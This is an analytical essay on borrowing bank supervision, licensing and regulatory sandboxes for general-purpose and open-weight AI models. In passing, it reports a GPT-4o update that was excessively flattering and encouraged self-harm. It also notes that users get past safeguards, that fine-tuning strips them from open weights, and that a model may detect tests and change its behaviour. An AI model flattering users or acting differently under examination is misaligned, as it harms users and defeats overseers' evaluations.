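# Applying Financial Supervision to General-Purpose AI: What Transfers and What Is Lost

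## Financial supervision and general-purpose AI: the background

Financial supervision is the oversight of banks, brokers and similar firms by officials who can obtain a firm's private information and have discretion to act on it. General-purpose AI models, the best known of which are the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many tasks, and companies build them into many products. Lawmakers, AI laboratories and researchers increasingly propose to oversee these models with tools from finance, such as licences, resident examiners and tests of managers' fitness. Financial regulators developed those tools for firms that they could identify, inspect and close, and some AI developers fit that description. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy, alter and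 run the model, so it is an open question whether rules built for licensed firms can govern it.

### How officials oversee a bank

Most regulators write rules and check that firms follow them, but bank supervisors also do more intrusive work. Woods (2026), in *Clinical supervision*, a lecture given as head of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), contrasts the factory inspector, who checks compliance at intervals, with the bank supervisor, who watches a firm continuously and judges its risks even when it has broken no rules. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets the international minimum standard for this work, and the powers it describes form a rough cycle.

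The cycle starts with authorisation. Only licensed institutions may take deposits from the public. Before granting a licence, the authority examines the applicant's owners, business plan, internal controls and starting capital. It also applies a fit-and-proper test to directors and senior managers, which covers their skills, integrity, available time and conflicts of interest. The authority can refuse a licence, or later revoke one that was based on false information.

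Once licensed, a bank must keep meeting the entry conditions, hold capital against losses, hold enough liquid assets to meet unexpected withdrawals, and tell the supervisor in advance about any substantial change in its activities or structure. The supervisor can block a buyer from taking control of the bank.

Banks also report figures on their assets, losses, large exposures and much else, both at regular intervals and on demand. All banks report for the same dates and on a comparable basis, so the supervisor can compare them. Supervisors or outside experts verify the figures, since a bank might send in wrong ones. Examiners may also question the board and staff and read the bank's records, including any that an outside service provider holds. In some countries supervisors have desks inside the banks.

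When examiners find a problem, the supervisor raises it with management or the board, sets out any significant correction in writing and asks for progress reports. If that fails, or the problem is serious enough, the supervisor can restrict the bank's business, impose fines, remove managers or even revoke the bank's licence. A bank that cannot survive needs an orderly closure. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023), a guide to US regulators written for Congress, distinguishes conservatorship, in which the regulator runs the failing firm as a going concern, from receivership, in which it winds the firm down.

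Securities regulation, which covers the sale and trading of shares, bonds and similar instruments, has a different philosophy from bank supervision. A company that sells shares to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publish detailed information about its business, managers and risks, and keep that information current. Registration does not mean the shares are a good investment, and the SEC generally cannot stop the company from taking risks. Securities regulators also tend to investigate complaints after the event, while bank supervisors monitor banks continuously. Labonte attributes the difference to who bears the loss. The government insures bank deposits but has promised investors very little, and one bank's failure can spread to others.

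The two systems also differ in that securities law pushes firms to disclose information, while bank supervision depends on keeping it confidential. US law protects that confidentiality with criminal penalties, and Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* recounts how this frustrates historians of the subject. The difference matters for AI because proposals borrow from both systems. A duty to publish safety tests resembles securities disclosure and helps customers who can decline to buy. It does much less for bystanders, who never chose the risk. The banking approach, in which an official looks inside the firm and can intervene, seems to suit them better.

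### What the cycle depends on

This machinery relies on four conditions, which established banks meet so routinely that they are easy to overlook.

Supervisors need a legal entity to deal with. According to the Bank of England's *The PRA's and FCA's Threshold Conditions*, a British deposit-taker must be a company or a partnership, a company incorporated in the UK must keep its head office there, and the applicant must be a firm that the PRA can effectively supervise. The Basel Committee's standard forbids licensing shell banks, which have no real presence in the country that licenses them. It also calls for a public list of licensed banks and restricts the use of the word "bank", so that anyone can tell which firms are licensed banks.

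The licence must be worth keeping. Economists call the relevant quantity franchise value, the present value of the profits that a firm expects to earn if it stays in business. An owner with a lot of it has a lot to lose. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, measured it with a ratio:

Q = (market value of equity + book value of liabilities) / (book value of assets − goodwill)

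If the market values a bank at $520 million and its assets would cost $500 million to replace, its Q, the ratio of the two, is 1.04 and its franchise is worth $20 million. In a sample of more than 100 US bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994, those with higher Q had less volatile share prices, held more capital and spread their loans more widely. That study extends earlier work by Keeley, who found that franchise value fell from the 1950s to the 1970s as competition grew. Keeley argued that the fall encouraged the risk-taking of the 1980s, when almost 100 US banks failed each year on average. These are correlations, and much of a bank's franchise value comes from efficiency and long relationships with borrowers, which regulators don't grant. But a bank that loses its licence can lose those profits too, which gives the threat of revocation its force.

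Examiners need records in one place, or at least under one management's control. A bank's board is responsible for all of its ledgers, loan files and committee minutes. If a contractor holds some of them, the supervisor has a right of access to those too.

Finally, an order to stop an activity has to actually stop it. US regulators can withdraw a bank's charter or deposit insurance, or seize the bank, and Labonte attributes banks' obedience to these "life-or-death" options.

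Finance does not always meet the conditions. Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer for a regulator to license. Labonte points out that regulators can still license the people who trade such a product or provide services for it, and can restrict what banks do with it. This worked slowly in the United States, where the industry grew well ahead of enforcement, regulators had to proceed case by case, and several prominent firms were abroad. This approach is probably the closest financial precedent for regulating a published AI model, because it moves regulators' attention from the maker of a product to the businesses around it.

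### How developers build and release a model

A developer makes a large language model by running text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), through a neural network and adjusting the network's weights so that it predicts the text better. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The finished model is a set of files, and who can control it afterwards depends largely on what the developer does with them.

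In a closed release, the developer keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and sells access through an interface, usually an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor every request. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that this lets the developer check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, look for misuse and enforce its terms of use. The developer can also repair or withdraw the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Closed release does not guarantee safety, because users find prompts that get past a model's safeguards and a developer may be unwilling to act on what it sees.

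An open-weight release puts the model's files on the internet. People who download them can run them on their own machines, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples), merge them with other models or compress them. Each change produces a derivative model. Users can easily switch off any filter that came with the original, and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard the developer trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering that model, which would make it harder to find, but it has no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing the copies they have.

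Some weaker forms of monitoring remain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers watch for abuse of comparable closed models, on the assumption that misuse of downloaded copies will look similar. They can also inspect derivatives that people post publicly and share warnings with one another. Developers can try to embed a watermark in a model's output or a fingerprint in its weights, though both are harder to maintain once users have the weights. The framework acknowledges that none of these measures closes the gap in what developers can see. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

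Developers therefore have to exercise most of their control before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that later users have less to unlock. In several studies that Casper and colleagues review, this reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but another study found one version of the method ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers can also release a model in stages, beginning with limited access, and change their plans if something unexpected turns up.

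Open models are too close behind closed models to ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests before the August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Openness also has benefits that a regulator would not want to lose. For instance, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, outside researchers could run safety studies on a system near the frontier without asking permission.

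### One model, five parties

A simple example helps to show who ends up with control of a model. Developer A trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights. Firm B fine-tunes them to answer questions about loans and publishes the result. Host C offers B's version on its site for anyone to download without an account, and also runs it on its own servers for paying customers. Bank D, one of those customers, uses the model to draft replies to borrowers. An anonymous user, E, downloads B's version and runs it on a home computer.

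| Party | What it knows | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | Its training data, its tests, the safeguards it trained in; perhaps nothing about B, D or E | Its own distribution of the model, and its next release |
| Firm B | Its added data and its own tests; little about A's data | Its own distribution of the altered version |
| Host C | D's account and payments, and D's requests if it logs them; of E, only that a download took place | D's access, and new downloads from its site |
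| Bank D | The purpose of the system, and how borrowers fare | Its own use |
| User E | Everything about E's own use | E's own use, which nobody else in the chain can stop |

Suppose A discovers, some months later, that the model gives usable help to people who want to break into banks' computers. With a closed model, A could replace the version on its servers and every customer would be using the new one. With open weights, A can publish corrected weights and a warning, but B then has to repeat its fine-tuning, C has to swap the files, and D has to test the new version before relying on it. Each has a reason to put this off. E, who may want the flaw, keeps the old copy. One advantage for D is that nobody can change the published file after D has tested it, though D still has to trust C to serve that same file.

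D is also the only one of the five that a financial supervisor already oversees. The OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* explains that financial rules generally apply whatever technology a firm uses. D must therefore answer for its replies to borrowers. The supervisor can probably see C's records through D, because C provides services to the bank. It is much less clear that the supervisor has a right of access to A and B, which have no contract with D, and the supervisor has no way to reach E. Casper and colleagues observe that chains like this one often cross national borders, and that the number of parties involved makes it difficult to decide who is accountable for a harm.

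### Why people borrow from finance

Finance is one of several fields proposed as a model for AI oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of three leading laboratories each named a different institution to copy that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the aviation regulator, and Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the International Atomic Energy Agency.

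One reason to model AI oversight on finance is speed. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear power is a poor model for AI because its technology changes slowly, while a trading floor can lose millions in seconds. Another reason is that the firms know more than the officials. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes supervision for AI partly for this reason, since officials who can see inside a company learn as the technology changes. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that both industries rely on opaque mathematical models that the executives who use them barely understand, and that boards and regulators understand even less.

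The remaining reason is harm to outsiders, on which the sources disagree. The AI Frontiers article recommends that AI developers learn how to account for it from environmental risk assessment, because most risk management exists to protect the organisation that does it. This fairly describes a bank's internal risk department, but public supervision of banks exists largely because of harm to outsiders. Woods cites research that puts the average cost of a financial crisis at around 43% of GDP, even when governments manage it well. Most of that cost falls on people other than the bank's executives and shareholders.

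The comparison with financial supervision is easiest to defend for frontier AI companies. There are few of them, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues makes their work relatively easy for the law to follow without a large expansion of the state. Even for these companies, the differences are considerable. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the oversight mechanisms it reviews as products of slower fields, designed to work within one country and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. This description does not fully fit banking, which has elaborate arrangements for cross-border supervision and whose crises do lasting damage. The paper's point about what is being examined holds up better. Bankers have always planned around their examiners, but a loan book does not react to being examined, whereas an advanced AI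 model may be able to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

The plainest difference is what supervisors try to keep healthy. Woods argues that nobody can meaningfully separate a bank's products from the firm, because the deposits and loans are the bank, so the public interest lies in the health of the bank itself. An AI developer, however, can be solvent and well managed and still release a dangerous model. With open weights, the model is completely separate from the firm. If a regulator closed one developer, others could carry on as before.

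## What research on policy transfer says about borrowed rules

Governments have long copied one another's laws, and political scientists and lawyers have studied the results. Most of these studies cover rules that moved from one country to another, so their findings need some adjusting before they apply to a rule that moves from banking to AI. They are still a good guide to what can go wrong when legislators take a rule out of the setting it was developed for.

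### Lesson-drawing and policy transfer

Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. In Rose's account, officials rarely look for alternatives to a policy until they are dissatisfied with it. They then search their own past or other places. Where they look depends partly on which places feel close to them and on which experts already know one another. They examine the programmes they find and finally forecast what would happen if they adopted one at home. Officials may be tempted to skip the forecast, because a programme's success elsewhere can look like enough evidence that it will work for them.

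Rose's point about searching may explain why the heads of three AI laboratories looked at the same problem in the same year and each recommended copying a different institution. People tend to borrow from fields they know, whether or not those fields fit best.

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh built a broader framework in the years that followed. They observed that governments borrow many different things, including goals, instruments, whole programmes, institutions and attitudes, and that the degree of borrowing varies too. A government may copy a policy outright, emulate the ideas behind it, combine pieces of several policies, or merely take inspiration from one. Dolowitz and Marsh also gave three reasons why transfers fail, each of which is easy to imagine for AI:

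- In an uninformed transfer, the borrower misunderstands how the original works. A lawmaker might propose registering AI models with an agency in the belief that registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission certifies a share as a good investment, which it does not.
- In an incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the original work. An AI regulator might get the bank examiner's right to read internal records without the secrecy laws that make banks more willing to be frank.
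- In an inappropriate transfer, the borrower understands the original and takes all of it, but the new setting is too different. An order to stop distributing a product works poorly if thousands of strangers already hold perfect copies.

These categories are useful as warnings but weaker as explanations, because after a transfer fails, a critic can nearly always find something that the borrower left out. In *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, Lodge and James (2003) made the more basic complaint that the main proponents of both concepts struggle to show that they differ from ordinary policy-making, in which officials always look around for ideas.

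Stone (2017), in *The Transfer of Policy Failure*, reconsidered what should count as failure. A policy that changes during transfer may have been adapted to its new setting rather than failed, and borrowers can also learn what to avoid. AI regulators may therefore learn as much from bank supervisors' mistakes as from their methods.

### The dispute over legal transplants

Lawyers have argued about the same problem since 1974, when two scholars published very different accounts of it. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that legal history is mostly a history of lawyers borrowing from other lawyers, often across societies with quite different economies, and denied that a society's laws usually grow out of the society itself. In a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, he wrote that lawmakers borrow to save effort, because "thinking is hard", and that the borrowed law may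 not serve society at large, or even its rulers. He also accepted that a rule changes somewhat when it is borrowed. His history therefore shows that lawmakers can easily adopt foreign rules, but not that those rules keep doing the same job.

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) asked whether borrowed rules would work in their new country. He placed legal rules on a continuum between a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another without any risk of rejection, and a kidney, for which rejection is the main worry. Montesquieu's eighteenth-century view would put nearly all laws near the kidney end, since he thought a nation's climate, religion, trade and customs shaped them. Kahn-Freund believed that industrialisation had loosened most of those ties. Even divorce law, which one would expect to depend heavily on religion and custom, had recently moved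 from Australia and New Zealand to England. But he thought that political ties had grown stronger. A rule might depend on how a country's constitution divides power, or on organised groups such as employers, unions and churches that keep the rule in place.

His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed heavily from American labour law. An American collective agreement was generally a formal document that a union and an employer had negotiated for a single plant, and a court could read it as a contract. A British agreement was often just a stage in a continuous negotiation, and much of its meaning depended on unwritten customs. The Act nonetheless adopted the American treatment of collective agreements as contracts. Its system for registering unions may have drawn on Australia's, where registration gave a union full access to compulsory arbitration. Britain rejected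 compulsory arbitration, so its unions lacked that incentive to register.

Kahn-Freund thought that rules protecting individual workers moved between countries more easily, although they too could be weakened in the process. The Act's protection against unfair dismissal was a weaker version of German law, under which a court could order an employer to take the worker back. A British worker could claim only compensation, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that courts do not enforce employment contracts.

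Much of this proved correct. Parliament repealed the Act later in 1974 but kept the rules on unfair dismissal. But the unions had fought the Act from the start and supported the party that repealed it, so it is hard to say whether poor fit or political opposition led to the repeal. Kahn-Freund would probably have counted the opposition as part of the poor fit.

In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) objected to the transplant metaphor because it allows only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection. His test case was good faith, a principle that a European directive had recently brought into British consumer contracts. German judges and professors had spent decades developing good faith into an elaborate system of doctrines, while British judges reason more from the facts of particular relationships, such as landlord and tenant. Teubner predicted that British judges would interpret the same words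 differently, and that their own habits of reasoning would change in the process. He called such a rule an irritant because it sets off unplanned changes in the surrounding law and is itself changed.

Teubner also revised Kahn-Freund's continuum. Some law is loosely coupled to society, meaning that it comes into contact with social life mainly when a dispute reaches a court. Lawmakers can transfer such law fairly easily. Other law is tightly coupled to one field, such as politics, the economy, technology, health or science. Transferring it will fail unless that field changes too, and changing a statute does not change a field like technology. Teubner thought Kahn-Freund singled out politics because he was writing during the Cold War.

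### What happened to copied laws

Case studies like these cannot show how often borrowed law works badly. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) looked for a pattern across 49 countries. They classed ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, as origins because these countries had developed their formal legal systems largely by themselves. The other 39 were transplants, which had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

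They then divided the transplant countries by how each had adopted foreign law. A country counted as receptive if it had adapted the law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because it adapted the law. Early drafts of its civil code followed French law, the final code drew mainly on German law, and the drafters left room for local custom throughout. Colombia, one of 28 unreceptive transplants, copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly, and the few changes it made appear to have been accidents.

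Berkowitz and colleagues wanted to know how well legal institutions worked in practice, which they called legality. They combined five survey scores from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the single combination of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. With these weights, the index can range from 0 to about 22. Berkowitz and colleagues then estimated how legality varied with how a country had received its law, which legal family the law came from (English, French, German or Scandinavian), and whether the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

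Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower than origins, or 0.7 of a standard deviation, after allowing for the other factors. Receptive transplants were statistically indistinguishable from origins. Having French law went with a loss of about 2.1 points, so the manner of borrowing mattered somewhat more than the choice of what to borrow. Legality also predicted national income. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head, which gives the indirect effect of an unreceptive transplant:

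0.329 × (−3.017) ≈ −1.0

A fall of 1.0 in the logarithm means an income about 63% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Berkowitz and colleagues compared the written protections for shareholders and creditors across their groups of origins and transplants, and found no statistically significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons. The groups had broadly similar laws on paper, but their courts and officials performed very differently, which is perhaps the most useful result for anyone thinking of borrowing a rule.

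The estimated size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. The sample has only 49 countries, and the researchers removed statistically insignificant variables one by one, which tends to make the remaining ones look more certain than they are. In coding receptiveness, Berkowitz and colleagues treated colonies such as Australia as familiar with English law because settlers had brought it with them. But the settlers also brought schools, money and trading links, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of knowing the law. Rich countries can also afford better courts, so part of the link between legality and income could run from income to legality.

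The Basel Committee designed its capital rules, which set how large a cushion banks must hold against losses, for large international banks, but many developing countries have adopted them. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter studied four East Asian countries after the 1997 financial crisis and described what he called mock compliance, in which governments formally accepted international standards but did not apply them in substance. In *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues found that regulators often adopted the newer Basel rules to reassure foreign investors and fellow regulators, even where the rules suited local banks poorly. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out at the time, had less reason to offer that reassurance and largely held back from adopting the rules.

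Similarly, a government that wants to be seen regulating AI could pass a law based on bank supervision without hiring anyone who can examine an AI model.

### From one industry to another

When Vietnam adopts a Basel rule, the rule still governs banks but has to work within a different state. Moving a rule from banking to AI within Britain or the United States changes the regulated product but keeps the same courts and civil service, so some of the obstacles identified in research on transfer between countries are smaller. Judges who already review bank regulators' decisions could review an AI regulator's without learning a foreign doctrine. An AI laboratory's lawyers probably know what a supervisory examination involves, but the engineers who would have to prepare for one may not, and that could matter as much as the lawyers' knowledge.

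Teubner's distinction between loose and tight coupling is more helpful here than Kahn-Freund's emphasis on constitutions. A duty to give officials truthful answers has little to do with what a company makes, so it would probably transfer intact from banking to AI. The power to close a failing firm is tightly coupled to banking. A published model can outlast its developer in a way that a deposit account cannot outlast its bank, so the same power, even in the same words, would accomplish much less if Parliament gave it to an AI regulator.

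Kahn-Freund also advised lawmakers to ask how far a foreign rule owes its existence to a distribution of power, including the power of organised interests, that their own country does not share. Banks accept intrusive supervision partly because in return they get benefits such as insured deposits and a licence that keeps out unlicensed competitors. AI developers have no such bargain with the state. Even if the largest ones struck a deal, developers abroad and anonymous users of open-weight models would not be parties to it. Borrowing bank supervision without a comparable bargain looks uncomfortably like the British union register, which Parliament set up without the access to arbitration that had made registration worthwhile in Australia.

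Berkowitz and colleagues measured how national legal institutions performed, so their results cannot be used to estimate the odds that a banking rule will work for software. But the advice to look past the text of a rule and ask what it relied on still applies.

### Four questions for a borrowed rule

This research suggests four questions to ask about any financial tool that someone proposes to use on AI:

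1. What problem did the tool solve in finance?
2. What supporting institutions did it need there?
3. Do those institutions exist for AI?
4. If they do not, what could replace them?

Asking what problem a rule was originally meant to solve guards against inappropriate transfer. A tool built to protect insured deposits, or to stop one bank's failure from spreading, may still be useful for AI, but somebody has to argue for it on new grounds because its record in finance is not enough.

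Supporting institutions are harder to identify, because the people who work with a tool every day take them for granted. Some are general conditions of financial oversight: a legal entity to deal with, a licence worth keeping, records under one management's control, and orders that actually stop an activity. Others are specific to each tool, such as a profession that can do the work or a court that will uphold it. Whether they exist for AI will often depend on the developer. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may satisfy a condition that an open-weight developer cannot.

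The last question allows for adaptation, since otherwise it would be too easy to reject every borrowed rule. A substitute does not have to resemble the original. When some cryptocurrencies turned out to have no issuer, regulators could still license the businesses that traded them. But a proposed substitute should exist, or at least have a plausible builder and budget. The questions do not produce a score, and two careful people could answer them differently.

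### A completed transfer: the regulatory sandbox

Lawmakers have already applied one financial tool to AI, the regulatory sandbox, so we can try the questions on it. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a new product under supervision for a limited time, usually with some rules relaxed or clarified. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first one in 2016. By 2022, regulators in 57 countries were running sandboxes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The European Union included sandboxes in its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that it adopted in 2024.

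The sandbox solved a problem that licensing had created. Running a regulated financial business in Britain without authorisation is a criminal offence. A start-up with a new way of making payments therefore had to get a licence before it could find out whether customers wanted the product, and investors had to decide whether to fund a firm that might never be allowed to trade. In the sandbox, the FCA could grant a restricted licence that covered only the test, waive or modify some of its rules, give the firm individual guidance, or state that it would not take enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed terms. Tests were small and short, which limited the damage if one went badly.

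*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) measures how entering the FCA's sandbox affected firms. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, and the paper uses the differences in timing to separate the effect of entry from industry trends. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. Hellmann and colleagues, studying the same sandbox, found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits beyond the participants.

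These results are good by the standards of regulatory experiments, but the FCA chose which firms to admit and may have picked firms that would have succeeded anyway. The results also mostly measure how the firms fared. That is reasonable, since *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), the working paper behind the study, describes access to capital as a key objective of sandboxes. But the same paper describes the other half of their purpose as staying alert to emerging risks, and a rise in funding does not show that the FCA spotted risks sooner or that customers were safer. This second purpose matters more for AI, where most of the public worry is about harm.

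The British scheme relied on a general licensing requirement, a regulator with power to relax it, and tests that the regulator could contain. The AI Act provides a regulator but no general licensing requirement. It bans a short list of practices, places duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Outside these rules, a company can usually put a new AI product on the market without permission. Even for most high-risk systems, the company carries out the required assessment itself. An authority that runs an AI sandbox therefore has no licence to grant early.

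The EU's AI sandboxes offer other benefits in place of permission to enter the market. Participants get advice on the Act's requirements and a final report they can use as evidence of compliance. If they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they are protected from administrative fines under the Act, although they remain liable for harm to other people. Some projects in the public interest may also reuse personal data that was collected for another purpose. These benefits are most useful to a company that expects to face the high-risk rules and is unsure how to meet them, so the developer of a low-risk product such as a recipe chatbot has little reason to apply.

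The British funding figures are therefore a poor forecast for AI. Investors might still treat admission to a sandbox as a sign of quality, and they would probably value clearer rules. But the sandbox also helped British firms past a legal barrier, and most AI firms face no such barrier.

The Act as originally adopted required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. Spain had set up its own by royal decree in 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would change parts of the Act's timetable and add a sandbox at EU level, so the number of sandboxes now running can't be reliably inferred from the original deadline.

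Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because a regulator must be able to contain a sandbox test. The FCA could limit a test to a few hundred customers and stop it if they started losing money. An AI authority could do much the same while a developer still holds the only copy of its model, and the test might well reveal problems worth fixing. After the developer publishes the weights, the authority can no longer limit who uses the model or end the experiment.

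## Licences and the question of who is covered

The sandbox helped firms overcome a licensing barrier that most AI companies do not face, though bills now before the US Congress would create one. Many other supervisory tools depend on licensing, because a licence determines which firms officials may examine, question and restrict. Lawyers call the boundary between those firms and everyone else the regulatory perimeter. For banks, it depends on a fairly clear activity, taking deposits, but nobody has yet found an equally clear criterion for AI.

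### How a financial licence works

Licensing prohibits people from doing certain kinds of business without permission. In Britain, anyone who runs a regulated financial business without authorisation or an exemption faces up to two years in prison. An unlicensed firm also generally cannot enforce its contracts against customers, and they can reclaim what they paid.

The entry conditions reverse the usual burden of proof. Under most laws an official has to show that a firm broke a rule, but an applicant for a bank licence has to show that it meets the conditions before it can trade. In return, the regulator must decide a complete application by a statutory deadline, and a refused applicant can take the case to a tribunal.

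Regulators rarely revoke a bank's licence, their final threat, because closing a bank hurts its depositors and borrowers as well as its owners. It can also take a lot of coordination. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a holding company in Luxembourg, licensed subsidiaries there and in the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London, so no single supervisor saw the whole group. After auditors documented fraud on a huge scale, regulators in several countries closed its offices on the same day in July 1991. A regulator acting alone would have left the rest of the group open. In 1995, a European directive required banks to keep their head offices in the country that licensed them.

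### How lending moved outside the perimeter

Firms can often find a business that resembles the licensed one but falls outside its legal definition. Shadow banking, the economists' term for bank-like activity outside the regulated banking system, has tended to grow when the rules for banks became more costly.

In the 1970s, American law capped the interest banks could pay on savings. When market rates rose well above the cap, savers moved to money market funds, which bought short-term debt, paid market rates and let investors withdraw on demand. The funds offered something close to a deposit without a bank licence, bank capital or deposit insurance. Their assets grew from less than $5 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982. In September 2008 one of the oldest, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on the debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors rushed to withdraw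 from similar funds, which the US Treasury then guaranteed.

Banks also moved some of their own lending off their books. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, studied conduits, shell companies that banks set up to buy mortgages and other loans using short-term debt. A bank generally had to hold $8 of capital against $100 of loans on its own books. If a conduit owned the loans and the bank only promised to lend to it in an emergency, American rules required about 80 cents. When investors stopped buying the conduits' debt in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses anyway.

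Governments tightened bank rules after that crisis, and more lending moved outside the banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) found that shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. It attributed roughly 60% of the growth to the heavier regulation of banks and 30% to better technology. Those percentages depend on the assumptions of an economic model, but the shift away from more heavily regulated lenders fits the earlier episodes.

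An AI licence would create similar incentives. A developer might keep a model just below the threshold or train it in another country. Frontier training requires large data centres, which are difficult to hide, so it may move outside the licence's coverage slowly. Altering a published model requires very little computing power, and I expect most avoidance to happen there.

Shadow banks also relied on licensed banks for credit and guarantees, so regulators could reach them indirectly, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs nothing further from its developer.

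### Compute, use or company

Legislators have tried to draw the perimeter around powerful models, around sensitive uses and around large companies.

The usual measure of a model's power is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train it. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

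Suppose the model that Developer A publishes in the five-party example has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, about 16 times as many as A's. An amendment added the condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that also uses a compute threshold and would make government testing before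 release compulsory for any developer above it.

A use-based law applies when someone uses AI for a sensitive purpose, whatever the size of the model. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and health care. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments.

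Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both as the main basis for frontier regulation and propose to cover companies instead. Their sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how heavy the duties should be, so their argument is about who is covered, and it is compatible with a licence but does not require one.

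### The case for covering companies

They first object that compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In the month of the California veto, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the much smaller o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold. Models of this kind also improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. A system made of hundreds of small models working together could also escape the threshold.

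Compute is also hard to count. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a regulator would have to decide whether the compute used to write it counts toward the total. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, the regulator would have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never clearly ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose the accounting that kept them below the threshold.

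A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. An agency could keep raising the threshold but would still be relying on a poor measure.

One alternative is to regulate a model only once it shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about how to recognise such abilities, and that finding out is much of the purpose of regulation. This approach would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

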